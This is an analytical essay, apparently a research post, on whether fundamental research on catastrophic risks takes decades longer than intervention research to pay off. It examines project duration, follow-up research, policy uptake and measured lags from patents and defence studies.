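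Steinhardt also recommends doing a quick check of every part before completing any of them. For instance, someone who needs a large dataset can look at a few thousand examples before preparing all of it. Similarly, a rough ten-hour estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe might provide much of the benefit of a 600-hour one. The argument is therefore stronger for quick fundamental work than for long research programmes.

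However, the order of the parts doesn't directly change the gap. When both answers are favourable, the original project takes 400 hours whichever part comes first. A better order saves time only on projects that fail, and those have no lag to include in the average.

### Whether the difference exceeds ten years

None of these studies directly compares how long the two kinds of research take. Fundamental research's unclear questions are some reason to expect it to take longer, but the S-curve isn't based on data, and Jones's results give little reason to expect fundamental research in particular to require longer training. Aird's 70% confidence that fundamental research takes longer seems a bit high.

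He is equally confident that the difference is under ten years, which seems too low a confidence, if anything. If intervention projects take 3 years on average, fundamental projects would have to average more than 13 for him to be wrong. A few extremely long projects could produce that average. For example, nine that take 3 years and one that takes 104 would be enough. But a project lasting a century would be many pieces of research by different people, and most of those years would count as follow-up. The age at which Jones's innovators began their careers rose by only about eight years, even over a century in which knowledge grew enormously.

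A difference of a few years seems more plausible, and which kind of research takes longer probably varies by field. Fundamental research will often take longer when researchers can test an intervention in a laboratory within months, but it may well finish first when testing the intervention means waiting for enough patients to die.

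## Why general findings need further research before anyone can act

If fundamental and intervention research take about the same time to conduct, a gap of several decades must come mostly from what happens after the finding. Aird was fairly confident that general findings often need follow-up research. That seems right, but it is less clear that the follow-up takes decades.

### From a probability to a plan

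Suppose volcanologists find that an eruption large enough to ruin harvests worldwide has a 0.5% chance of happening in the next 50 years, rather than the 0.1% everyone had assumed. A government that believes them still has to find out which actions would reduce the harm. It could store grain, develop foods that grow without sunlight, or negotiate an agreement that keeps countries exporting food during a famine.

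Then it has to find out which of these would work. The grain might rot before any eruption, the new foods might cost too much, and countries might break the agreement once their own people were hungry. Somebody also has to work out who can act, since an agriculture ministry can probably store grain but can't make an export agreement on its own.

The finding doesn't answer these questions because it bears on every response in the same way. The expected benefit of a response is roughly

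chance of the eruption × lives the response would save if it happened

When the chance of an eruption goes up fivefold, the expected benefit of every response does too. So if grain stores saved twice as many lives per dollar as new foods before the finding, they still do. The government has learned that preparing for eruptions deserves more money compared with other things, but the finding doesn't help it decide how to prepare.

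A study of one of the new foods, by contrast, helps the government choose among responses to an eruption but gives it no reason to prepare for one. Intervention research therefore sometimes needs fundamental research as follow-up, and any years spent on that follow-up reduce the gap between how long the two kinds of research take to pay off.

### A model of the delay

Suppose follow-up has three stages, one for each question (which actions, which of them work, who can take them). Suppose also that each stage takes 5 years, with 2 years before someone with the time and money takes up the question and 3 years for the work itself. Follow-up then adds 15 years if each stage has to wait for the one before, or 5 years if all three start at once.

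Suppose also that each stage has a 0.7 chance of producing a usable answer, independently of the others. Then about 34% of findings (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) get through all three stages. These numbers are illustrative, but changing them one at a time shows which matter most.

| Version of the model | Years added | Findings that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Three stages in sequence | 15 | 34% |
| Three stages in parallel | 5 | 34% |
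| In sequence, but someone has already completed one stage | 10 | 49% |
| In sequence, with 1.5 years of work per stage | 10.5 | 34% |
| In sequence, with a 1-year wait per stage | 12 | 34% |
| In sequence, with a 10-year wait per stage | 39 | 34% |
| In sequence, with a 0.9 chance of success per stage | 15 | 73% |
| In sequence, repeating failed stages until they succeed | 21 on average | 100% |

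Running the three stages in parallel takes a third as long as running them in sequence, which brings the answer ten years sooner. It also costs more, because the funder pays for later stages even when an earlier one fails. An average finding requires 3 studies in parallel, compared with 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 2.19 in sequence, so the funder pays for about 37% more research. Some stages can't overlap, because someone has to think of a response before anyone can test it. But lawyers can work out who controls food exports before anyone knows whether an export agreement would hold.

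The chance of success mostly affects how many findings pay off, not when, but it also affects the average lag if findings need different numbers of stages. Suppose half need one five-year stage and half need five in sequence. If every finding succeeded, the average delay would be 15 years. With a 0.7 chance of success per stage, 70% of the one-stage findings succeed but only 17% of the five-stage ones, and the average delay among successes falls to about 9 years. An average over successes can therefore understate how long follow-up takes, because findings that need more stages are less likely to succeed and be counted.

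Waits before each follow-up study could add up to a delay of several decades. Three studies of 3 years each take only 9 years, so for follow-up to take 40 years, the wait before each one would have to average more than 10 years. That could happen if nobody noticed the finding, or if nobody could use it yet.

### Waiting for a missing complement

Some findings are useful only in combination with something that doesn't exist yet, such as an instrument, a dataset or a question in another field. For example, the American Physical Society dates the principle behind the laser to 1917, when Albert Einstein described stimulated emission, in which radiation prompts atoms or molecules to emit more of it. Charles Townes had studied molecules as a physicist and worked on wartime radar as an engineer. According to the American Institute of Physics, he realised in 1951, 34 years after Einstein described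 the principle, that molecules in a cavity like those used for radar might generate radiation by themselves. His team had a working device, the maser, two or three years later, in 1953 or 1954 (the two organisations disagree about the year).

One striking case doesn't show how common such waits are. A better source is research on "sleeping beauties", papers that other researchers ignore for years and then suddenly cite a lot. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers from more than a century of natural and social science. Earlier studies had picked arbitrary thresholds for how long a paper must go unnoticed. Ke and colleagues instead gave every paper a score, *B*, that compares its citations with a straight line from its first year to its best year:

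line(*t*) = *c*(0) + (*c*(*m*) − *c*(0)) × *t* ÷ *m*

*B* = the sum, from *t* = 0 to *m*, of (line(*t*) − *c*(*t*)) ÷ max(1, *c*(*t*))

Here *c*(*t*) is the number of citations in year *t* after publication, and *m* is the year with the most. A paper whose citations rise steadily to their peak scores 0. A paper with no citations in years 0 to 9 and 20 in year 10 scores 90. A paper with no citations until year 50, when it gets 20, scores 490.

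The 15 highest-scoring papers took 46 to 101 years for their citations to take off, with a median of 67. They include Karl Pearson's 1901 paper related to principal component analysis, a statistical method, which took off in 2002, and a 1958 method for making graphitic oxide, which took off in 2007. These papers are extreme cases because they were selected for their high scores. About 99% of papers scored below 33, well short of the ten-year example. According to *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets*, Glänzel and Garfield had earlier estimated that 1.3 papers in 10,000 go from initial neglect to high citation. Ke and colleagues argue that such papers are less exceptional than this suggests, because the scores vary continuously and any cut-off is arbitrary.

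Their data also fit the idea of a missing complement. About 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. For example, researchers paid little attention to Zachary's 1977 anthropology paper on conflict in small groups until network scientists used its data to test methods for finding communities in networks. In physics, the missing complement was sometimes an experimental technique. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) describes important papers that lay dormant for decades until a new technique revived them.

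A long wait is also a sign that a finding may never be used. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* reports that a deeply neglected paper's chance of becoming widely cited falls rapidly the longer it is neglected. Van Raan and Winnink (2019) found the same in medicine, in *The occurrence of ‘Sleeping Beauty’ publications in medical research*. A funder should therefore expect that a finding unused for 20 years will probably stay unused.

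### Neglect by scientists and use by inventors

In *Sleeping beauties cited in patents*, van Raan (2017) checked whether patents cited once-neglected papers, as a sign of practical use. He took papers published between 1980 and 1994 that averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then at least five a year for the next ten.

| Field | Neglected papers | Share cited in patents | Average years from publication to first citing patent |
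|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 389 | 16% | 13.7 |
| Chemistry | 265 | 35% | 12.4 |
| Engineering and computer science | 367 | 29% | 11.8 |

Van Raan found these shares surprisingly high because patents cite only about 4% of all papers. But the neglected papers all eventually became highly cited, so comparing them with all papers makes their shares look more impressive than they should. He also examined 77,420 papers from the same fields and years that passed the same citation test in their first ten years, and patents cited 29% of them. Neglected papers that eventually become prominent therefore seem about as likely to be cited in a patent as papers that were prominent from the start.

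They take longer to get there, but by much less than ten years:

| Published | Neglected for ten years | Highly cited from the start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–82 | 14.3 years | 12.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 1983–85 | 14.0 years | 10.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 1986–88 | 13.8 years | 8.0 years | 5.8 years |
| 1989–91 | 11.4 years | 7.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 1992–94 | 10.2 years | 6.5 years | 3.7 years |

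A decade of neglect by scientists was associated with only 2 to 6 extra years before a patent first cited the paper. One reason is that inventors sometimes noticed a paper before scientists did. A patent cited Birks and Li's 1992 paper on the shape of optical fibres after 4 years, and scientists took another 7 to start citing it heavily. The difference is probably larger than it looks, because the patent data ended in 2013, before patents had cited the slowest papers. A citation in a patent doesn't prove that the inventor needed the paper, since patent examiners can add references too.

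Not all of these papers were waiting for a complement. Van Raan examined the five that became most cited. Tassiulas and Ephremides had published on radio networks in 1992, when few others worked on the topic, and citations to their paper rose sharply in 2003 as interest grew. The other four papers were on topics that already had some research. One was a chemistry paper that other chemists barely cited even while interest in its topic was rising. They seem to have overlooked it, so a good literature review might have shortened the wait, which it couldn't have done for Einstein.

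### How soon people invent what has become possible

If missing complements cause most of the delay, people should act fairly quickly once the last complement arrives. The writer Brian Potter recently tested something like this for inventions, using the AI model Claude to assess whether each of a wide range of them could have been invented earlier. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) summarises the answer as mostly no, because useful technologies tend to appear soon after they become possible.

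Powered flight, for example, needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such engines existed from about 1880, so the earliest feasible date for powered flight was the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. The delay was much longer for the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete.

Potter's result suggests that waits caused purely by inattention are usually short. But Marginal Revolution counts the Wright brothers as only just behind, although their delay of around 15 years is as long as all three stages of the model above combined. Potter also measures each delay from when the last complement arrived, which leaves out the time an early idea spent waiting for it. For Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter, that wait was centuries. The dates depend on an AI model's estimates of what was feasible, though Potter has published the prompt and the output for each invention.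 His list also can't include inventions that have long been possible but that nobody has made yet, so it probably understates how long people take.

The result may not apply well to catastrophes. Crawford (2022) argues that a delay needs explaining only if an invention was technically possible and also had a market. Aeroplanes had buyers, but few people will pay for food they would need only after an eruption with a 0.5% chance of happening. A response to such an eruption could therefore be technically possible for decades without anyone developing it. In that case the missing complement is demand, which more research may not create.

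### Findings that need no follow-up

The delay can also disappear, because one unfavourable finding is enough to rule out a response. If researchers found that a large eruption would leave most countries without electricity for months, a funder could immediately drop any food that has to be made in a factory with mains power, without first finding out what it would cost. The funder might still need years to find a better use for the money.

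A general finding can also lead funders to move money between existing programmes. Suppose a food programme costs \$10 million and would save a million lives if the eruption happened. At a 0.1% chance of eruption, it saves 1,000 lives in expectation, and at 0.5% it saves 5,000. If a pandemic programme with the same budget saves 3,000, raising the estimate from 0.1% to 0.5% reverses their order, and a funder could switch at the next grant round. But the food programme only comes out ahead if the chance is above 0.3%. If the volcanologists had estimated 0.25%, the funder would have been right not to switch, even though that is two and a half times the earlier estimate.

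This case is quick only because someone has already designed the food programme and estimated how many lives it would save. Many of the problems longtermists work on have few such programmes, so longtermists will probably see benefits this quickly less often than, say, funders of malaria prevention.

### Whether research runs in one direction

The model assumes that general findings come before research on specific actions. People disagreed about this order in the comments on a post by Rozendal and colleagues, which arranged research in levels from values through strategy to tactics. Max, one of the commenters, thought Rozendal and colleagues underestimated the back-and-forth between levels. Research on tactics can raise new strategic questions and resolve old ones.

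He was therefore quite pessimistic about strategy research that doesn't draw on tactics research or data. He thought only a very limited amount of it could be useful, and that effective altruists had already done most of that work on existential risk. He agreed that abstract work had produced some valuable insights, such as that humans cause much more existential risk than nature does. But he expected the remaining questions to be either very intractable or answerable only by someone who knew a specific context well, for instance from working inside an organisation. He thought useful strategic work was more like executives debating their company's plans than Newton working out his mechanics. He would rather have seen people collect better data on AI or interview US officials about how they understood it.

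In reply, Rozendal conceded that the real process was very iterative and wrote that they had presented the levels as a one-way process for clarity. Kristoffersson agreed that no useful strategy research could be completely free of tactics and data, but thought that a fairly small amount of both could support highly valuable work. He added that deciding which data to gather was itself a strategic question. Rozendal also defended the word "research", arguing that good company strategies rest on a lot of it and that the executives' debates raise questions that someone then has to study.

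The remaining dispute was about how much general research people can usefully do with only a little contact with practice. Max's main evidence was that he could name fewer valuable outputs from the previous five years than he would have expected, given the resources already invested. The need for long follow-up research could explain why no government had acted on the findings yet, but not why the findings themselves were hard to name.

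If the back-and-forth matters as much as both sides seem to accept, a one-way chain can be slower than it is in the model. Suppose the general research takes 5 years and the three follow-up stages take another 15, but after the second follow-up stage people discover that the original question was wrong and start again. They lose 15 years, so the total rises from 20 years to 35. If six months of talking to the relevant officials at the start would reliably reveal the mistake, those months are worthwhile whenever the chance of such a mistake exceeds about 3%.

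The back-and-forth between general research and work on tactics also makes it harder to attribute the delay to either one. When a general study draws on earlier work on tactics, some of the research that would otherwise have followed the study is already done. This shortens the study's own lag, but a funder starting from nothing would still have to pay for the work on tactics and wait years for it.

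## How long decision-makers take to use research

Decision-makers can take many years to use research. This last part of the lag delays the payoff from both kinds, so it widens the gap between them only if decision-makers act more slowly on general findings than on specific ones.

Research can influence decisions by two routes. An official may apply a specific result to a specific choice, or ideas from research may spread until officials see a problem differently and choose differently. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, argue that people put too much emphasis on the first route, in which a decision-maker starts with a question, searches for evidence, weighs it and applies it. It does not follow from this distinction that intervention research takes the first route and fundamental research the second, or that the second is slower.

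### Acting on a specific result

The best evidence on the direct route comes from Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments there with an association of municipalities (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021).

In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then spend lottery tickets for a trip to the United States on learning the result of one of four trials, and on average they gave up tickets worth about \$36. Those who saw a result moved their estimate roughly a third of the way towards it, although about a quarter of officials didn't change theirs. They gave more weight to larger trials, but no more to trials in developing countries than to trials in the US. This all happened within minutes, so it shows that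 officials were willing to change their minds, but not that they would change a policy.

The second experiment tested whether showing mayors research changed policy. At a convention in late 2016, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. When surveyors phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the control group were using reminders. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used them by about 10 percentage points.

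That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. The effect averaged only about 4 points across everyone invited, most of whom did not attend. The letters were cheap and easy to send, and some mayors may have responded to the idea of reminders rather than the evidence for it. Still, some municipalities apparently went from hearing about research to using it in under two years.

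But this experiment measured the delay only from the briefing onward. The presenter described studies from as far back as 1996, so a mayor who adopted reminders in 2017 was acting partly on a 21-year-old result. Most of that delay came before anyone told the mayor about the result. A funder who wants to shorten the delay might do better to pay for more briefings than for another trial.

### Why tested ideas go unused

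Even officials who help run a trial, and so don't have to wait to hear about it, often leave the result unused. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities had run with a behavioural science team between 2015 and 2019. Each trial tested a change to a letter, email or similar message, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid fine. City staff had helped design the messages, and the cities had already dealt with most legal and political obstacles. Two to six years later, the researchers asked whether each city had used a tested version after the trial ended.

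| Trials | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| All 73 | 27% |
| The city already sent a similar message (21 trials) | 67% |
| The message was new (52 trials) | 12% |
| Positive and statistically significant result | 30% |
| Positive but not significant result | 25% |
| Negative result | 25% |
| The city's contact for the trial still worked there | 33% |
| The contact had left | 19% |

The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities were about as likely to adopt a message that had done worse than the alternative as one that had done better, but not by a statistically significant margin. Whether the city was already sending something similar mattered most. It made a difference of 55 percentage points, while researchers and other forecasters had expected 11.

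DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. Changing the wording of a letter that already goes out every month takes little effort, whereas a new letter needs staff, a budget and someone to remember it. The pattern was similar for online messages, so printing costs don't explain it. When asked what would help, city employees put priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

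Decision-makers may take longer to use fundamental research, since a general finding often requires a new process. But some general findings fit into an existing one. A funder that already multiplies the chance of each catastrophe by the harm it would do can change a probability from 0.1% to 0.5% in an afternoon. By contrast, a well-tested shelter design will go unused if no agency builds shelters. So how quickly people use a finding may depend more on whether a process for using it already exists than on whether it is general or specific.

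Inertia may also have more effect on whether research pays off than on when it does. Once a city has stopped sending a trial letter and the people who ran the trial have left, the city seems unlikely to start sending it again years later. The average lag doesn't include such a trial, because its findings were never put to use. If general findings need new routines more often, a smaller share of them would pay off, but those that did wouldn't necessarily take longer.

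### How ideas spread without a decision

Carol Weiss and colleagues at Columbia University asked 155 senior officials in American mental health agencies whether they consciously used social science research in reaching decisions. Weiss, in *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), sorted their answers as follows:

| Answer | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| Never | 11% |
| Not consciously | 22% |
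| Yes, but described no way of using it | 10% |
| Yes, and described general uses | 50% |
| Yes, and described specific uses | 7% |

Only about 11 people could describe a specific use of research. One was a federal official whose institute had put more emphasis on outpatient care because data showed that most alcoholics could be treated that way. Far more officials said research gave them a sense of direction or helped them keep up with their field. One psychiatrist had read an article about diagnostic labels and become more aware that they could harm patients.

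Weiss called this gradual absorption "knowledge creep", and had earlier written about the "enlightenment function" of research. She thought officials use research more to orient themselves to problems than to find solutions. Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career trying to bring research and policy closer together, thinks this kind of use is probably far more common than direct use.

Weiss also doubted that large organisations make policy mainly through identifiable decisions. Often many offices take small steps, nobody sees where they are leading, and the result becomes a policy that someone may later approve formally. In such cases uptake has no clear end date. (The National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) likewise warns that people define "use" differently in different settings, which is the endpoint problem again.)

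The interviews are good evidence that the indirect route is common, but they provide little evidence of how long it takes. Officials described their own habits, and few could trace an idea back to a study, let alone date it. In 1993 Weiss suggested that decision-makers might take 5 or 10 years or more to respond to an accumulation of consistent evidence, but she qualified the figure with "perhaps".

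Intervention research also reaches decision-makers by the indirect route. Many of the general uses that officials described involved evaluations of which treatments worked, which gave them a general sense of what to try. Similarly, a department in one of the US cities dropped the text reminders it had tested for court hearings but went on to send similarly worded texts about citations. If both kinds of research often spread this way, the slow route lengthens both lags.

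In 1988 the political scientist Paul Sabatier drew on Weiss's observation to argue that policy change should be studied over a decade or more. A shorter study would miss the gradual influence that Weiss described, and a programme usually has to be designed, put into practice and revised before its success can be judged. Sabatier's decade is a recommended length of study. It is sometimes taken as evidence that research takes ten years to affect policy, but a ten-year study can find effects that appeared in the second year.

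His theory does give one good reason to expect slower uptake of general findings. He saw policy as a contest between coalitions of officials, interest groups, journalists and researchers who share basic beliefs. Coalition members change their minds about policy instruments fairly readily, but they defend their basic beliefs and usually lose influence only after some outside shock. A study of which reminder letter works best threatens nobody, but a finding that a defence ministry is preparing for the wrong catastrophe threatens a lot of people and might not be used until they retire or lose power. Many general findings are much less threatening than that, though.

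### Waiting for a window

John Kingdon studied how issues reach the US government's agenda, using 247 interviews with people involved in federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams that run largely independently: problems that people notice, policies that specialists develop, and politics, such as elections and changes in the national mood. Major change becomes likely when the three come together, in what he called a policy window. These windows close quickly, so advocates need a proposal ready beforehand.

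Kingdon also found that academics and researchers had more influence on the alternatives officials considered than on which problems they took up. Weiss, by contrast, thought research mostly helped officials understand problems. Both could be right, since an official can understand a problem better without moving it up the agenda. But if Kingdon's finding holds generally, it favours intervention research, which supplies alternatives.

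Windows for using research can widen or narrow the gap in a particular case. Suppose decision-makers can act on research only every ten years, in years 10, 20 and so on. An intervention study that is ready in year 4 and a general finding that is ready in year 9 are both used in year 10, so a gap of five years disappears. If the general finding is ready in year 11 instead, it isn't used until year 20, and a gap of seven years becomes ten. Averaged over all possible starting dates, regular windows delay each piece of research by five years, so the average gap stays the same.

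General findings may even have an advantage, because they can use more windows. Suppose windows open at random, once every ten years on average in each policy area. Then

average wait for the first window = 10 years ÷ number of areas where the finding is useful

For a study of one food that matters only to agricultural policy, the average wait for a policy window is 10 years. For an estimate of the chance of famine that matters to agriculture, trade, defence, foreign aid and science funding, it is 2 years if windows in the five areas open independently. This advantage requires somebody to have already worked out what the estimate implies in each area, and it disappears if they have done so for only one. The first decision the estimate affects may also be a minor one.

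### A slow programme and a fast warning

Research on school deworming in Kenya is a well-known case of intervention research that affected policy, and it took well over a decade to do so. In 1998 the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer began studying a programme that gave deworming pills to children in 75 primary schools, with some schools starting later than others so that the researchers could compare them. They found that treatment reduced school absence by about a quarter, and they circulated their results in 2001 and published them in 2004. Kenya's government held its first national round of deworming in 2009, but the programme then stalled until its relaunch in 2012.

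The lag was therefore 11 years to the first national round and 14 to the relaunch. The results were circulating after 3 years, so uptake took the other 8 or 11, even though the advice was very easy to act on. The pills were cheap and familiar, and schools could hand them out.

By comparison, research on nuclear winter reached a head of government in about 14 months. In December 1983 five scientists, including Carl Sagan, published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cool the land severely for weeks or months. Their finding counts as fundamental research in Aird's sense because it was relevant to arms control, nuclear targeting, civil defence and food supplies. President Reagan brought up the danger in a newspaper interview in February 1985, and the Pentagon sent Congress a report on it the next month.

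It is much less clear whether the nuclear winter paper changed policy. People who think it did can point to Mikhail Gorbachev's statement in 2000 that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. They can also point to the treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles that the superpowers signed in December 1987, four years after the paper, and to the world's nuclear stockpile, which had begun to shrink by then.

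In its report, however, the Pentagon saw no need to change course and presented nuclear winter as another reason for policies it already supported, including missile defence. In 1986 two climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, argued that the cooling would be much milder than first estimated. Gorbachev also had economic reasons to cut military spending, and Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before 1983. Gorbachev's testimony is the strongest evidence of influence, but he gave it over a decade later, and leaders may prefer to remember being persuaded by science.

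Nuclear winter research had a short lag if the endpoint is awareness. If the endpoint is a changed decision, the lag might be about four years, or the research might not have changed any decision. The speed was probably also due in large part to Sagan publicising the result in a mass-market magazine and at a conference weeks before the paper appeared, and to governments already having people working on nuclear arms.

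These cases make it hard to believe that decision-makers always use specific advice quickly and general findings slowly. But we can't estimate the average difference in uptake time from them, since people remember nuclear winter partly because it spread so fast.

### Theorists and practitioners

In longtermism, the obstacle may be that researchers and officials don't use each other's work. *A practical guide to long-term planning*, a 2021 forum post, describes the problem from the perspective of Sam, who had spent two years advising government officials. Sam saw theorists wondering why policymakers didn't listen to them, while policymakers wondered why academics didn't produce anything relevant. Some points that seemed obvious to Sam struck researchers as novel and useful, and some of their work made no sense to Sam.

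Sam found plenty of research about the world a thousand or more years from now, but thought it would rarely help anyone set policy goals, because governments seldom set targets more than about 30 years ahead. British ministers expect to stay in office for about two years at most, and the UK's planning for national risks looked only two years ahead.

Sam's possible explanations were that the researchers had other aims, were doing relevant work in private, or were in no hurry. Someone who expects humanity to have a very long future might be content to spend a century working out whether longtermism is true and another working out which tools to use. In that case, a long lag would partly reflect what researchers wanted.

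A commenter named Toby replied that the two camps were doing different jobs. Longtermists mainly use their concern for the future to choose which problems to work on, such as existential risk, and he thought much of the benefit comes from that first choice. Long-term planning takes a problem that someone has already chosen and looks for better ways to solve it. On this view, ministries are the wrong place to look for the uptake of fundamental research. One should look at people choosing careers and at funders choosing causes, who may act much sooner. (How quickly longtermist organisations do so is a separate question.)

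Sam mostly agreed, but thought that reducing the risks would still require practical plans, except where the solution was mainly technical. Sam also wanted more of some kinds of general research, including estimates of existential risk over the next 25 years or less. Such estimates are broad enough to be fundamental research. Sam found much of the existing work hard to use because of its timescale and how speculative it was. Researchers could change both without narrowing their questions.

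One person's experience, mostly of British policy, is limited evidence for a general divide between researchers and decision-makers. Weiss and Weiss (1981), in *Social scientists and decision makers look at the usefulness of mental health research*, compared the views of 155 decision-makers and 100 social scientists and found that both groups judged research in much the same ways. The social scientists had expected more disagreement than there was. Officials are far more familiar with mental health research than with the distant future, so longtermists may well face a wider divide, but their impression that they do isn't enough to establish it.

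### Whether general understanding has less influence

In response to the worry that decision-makers will ignore or misunderstand fundamental research, Aird argued that it would still affect some important decisions, sometimes through intermediaries such as research institutes that advise governments. He also thought intervention research faced a similar problem.

The US cities support that last point. Their staff helped produce specific, local, cheap advice, yet left nearly three quarters of it unused. If officials ignore so much research designed for them, being ignored is hardly a special problem for fundamental research. In Weiss's interviews, seven times as many officials described general uses of research as specific ones. This might suggest that general ideas have more influence, but an official who says that research provides "direction" may be describing something that never changed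 a decision.

Aird is right about intermediaries, but they can disappear. One of his examples was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Another commenter on Sam's post pointed out that the institute's researchers advised governments and AI companies. Sam conceded that its work ranged from abstract to practical questions, but still thought that people expected more practical answers from such organisations than they got. The institute closed in 2024. If a general finding depends on a few people to explain it to officials, losing them could delay its use by years or prevent it altogether.

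His answer shows only that fundamental research has some influence, which few people would deny, and not that decision-makers use general findings as quickly as specific ones. The evidence on speed is thin, but the ranges overlap almost completely. Specific results took from under 2 years in Brazil to 11 in Kenya, while general ideas took possibly 4 years in the case of nuclear winter and 5 to 10 or more by Weiss's tentative estimate. An average difference of a few years in either direction seems most plausible, though general findings are somewhat more likely to be slower because some of them conflict with what powerful people believe. Uptake alone could add several decades to the gap only if decision-makers treated the two kinds of research far more differently than they did in any of these cases.

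## Measured lags in technology and medicine

Economists and government agencies have directly measured long parts of the lag, usually the time from a paper or grant to a patent, drug or weapon. The most useful studies measure more basic and more applied research in the same way, because a 20-year lag for basic research isn't evidence of a gap if applied research in the same field takes just as long.

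The studies classify research by how far it is from a patent, by what the researchers were trying to do, or by the kind of grant that paid for it, rather than by Aird's distinction. The measured gap depends a good deal on which classification they use.

### Distance from a patent

In *The Dual Frontier*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) used citations to connect 4.8 million US patents with 32 million scientific papers. A paper has a distance of 1 if a patent cites it, 2 if no patent cites it but a paper at distance 1 does, and so on.

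On average, papers at distance 1 came out 6.66 years before the patent, and papers at distance 6 came out 19.62 years before it. The difference is about 13 years, or 2.6 years per step.

Computer science patents are among the most likely to cite a paper. Patents rarely cite mathematics papers directly, although many are connected to them through a chain of other papers. A theorem should therefore usually take longer to reach a patent than a new computing method. But even the long chains take much less time than the upper end of Aird's range. In *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017), an article from his business school, Jones concludes that discoveries pay off in "a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years".

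Some of the 13 years is built into the measure, because papers normally cite only work that already exists, so every extra step has to add some time. The data show how large this effect is, and 2.6 years per step is fairly small.

We also can't infer much from distance about what the researchers wanted. People at universities and non-profit institutions wrote nearly 80% of the papers that patents cite directly, so a good deal of basic research may be at distance 1.

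A citation also doesn't show that the later work needed the earlier paper. An inventor may cite a paper as background, or to explain what is new about the invention. Long chains are even weaker evidence. If each citation had a 50% chance of reflecting something the later work needed, only about 1.6% of six-step chains would consist entirely of such citations. Including citations that the later work didn't need may help explain why Ahmadpoor and Jones could connect 80% of papers cited at least once to a later patent. Their lags are probably a better measure of how soon an idea could have contributed to an invention than of how soon it did.

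### Project Hindsight and TRACES

Two American studies in the 1960s sorted research by its aim, which is closer to Aird's approach. They reached nearly opposite conclusions about basic research.

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969) is the final report of a study of what the US Department of Defense had gained from its research. Teams of specialists took 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, mines and a transport aircraft, and looked for the science and technology that earlier systems had lacked. They traced each advance back to "events", in which somebody had a new idea and tested it, and documented 710 of them.

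The report distinguishes directed basic research, which is done to solve a specific assigned problem, from undirected basic research, which is done to expand scientific knowledge. Events in directed basic research were used in a system about nine years after they were conceived. Some events in undirected basic research took 20 years or more.

By comparison, Sherwin and Isenson, two of the project's leaders, reported in *Project Hindsight* (1967) that highly applied research often took 5 to 10 years to be used in a system. So directed basic research was about as fast as applied research, and a gap of ten years or more appears only for undirected research. Fundamental research in Aird's sense falls somewhere between directed and undirected research, because the researchers have a use in mind but nobody has assigned them a problem and is waiting for the answer.

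Hindsight became better known for Sherwin and Isenson's report that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95% of the events and that only 0.3% came from undirected science. That is about two events out of 710, so the 20-year figure for undirected research is based on very few cases.

In response, the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study examined five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a technique for studying molecules by trapping them in a solid). It concluded that all five originated in "nonmission" research, which people do to understand something without special regard for its application. About 70% of the events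 it traced were nonmission research.

The most common explanation for the disagreement is how far back each study looked. Hindsight left out everything before 1945, so it covered about 20 years. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. Its history of magnetic ferrites spans more than half a century, from work on crystals in 1895 to the ferrites' first commercial use in computers in the 1950s.

TRACES also compared when the two kinds of research took place:

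| Years before the innovation | Non-mission events already completed | Mission-oriented events already completed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

Interpolating between these figures, half of the non-mission events had happened by about 25 years before the innovation, and half of the mission-oriented events by about 15 years before. The implied gap is about ten years. (Because both kinds of event led to the same innovations, the gap is again just the difference between their dates.)

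The same figures indicate how much the look-back period explains. If TRACES had counted only events from the 20 years before each innovation, it would have kept 30% of its non-mission events and 62% of its mission-oriented ones. The share of non-mission research would then have fallen from 70% to about 53% if all other events followed the mission-oriented pattern, or to about 41% if they had all happened within those 20 years. Both shares are still more than a hundred times Hindsight's 0.3%.

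So the look-back period explains only part of the disagreement, and the definitions probably matter more. Hindsight counted research as undirected only if it was not clearly part of a larger programme coordinated by an agency with a mission. Semiconductor research done out of curiosity would not have counted if it belonged to a defence programme. TRACES had much less detailed rules and let the team studying each innovation classify the events behind it. It also studied civilian innovations instead of weapons. Both sponsors had an interest in the result, since the Department of Defense mostly funded directed research and the National Science Foundation mostly funded undirected research.

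The dates of Hindsight's 710 events do not rule out a few important scientific discoveries just beyond the study's 20-year limit, because most of the events concerned technology. Events became rare well before the limit, which might suggest that older research mattered little, but this shows mainly that the technology was recent.

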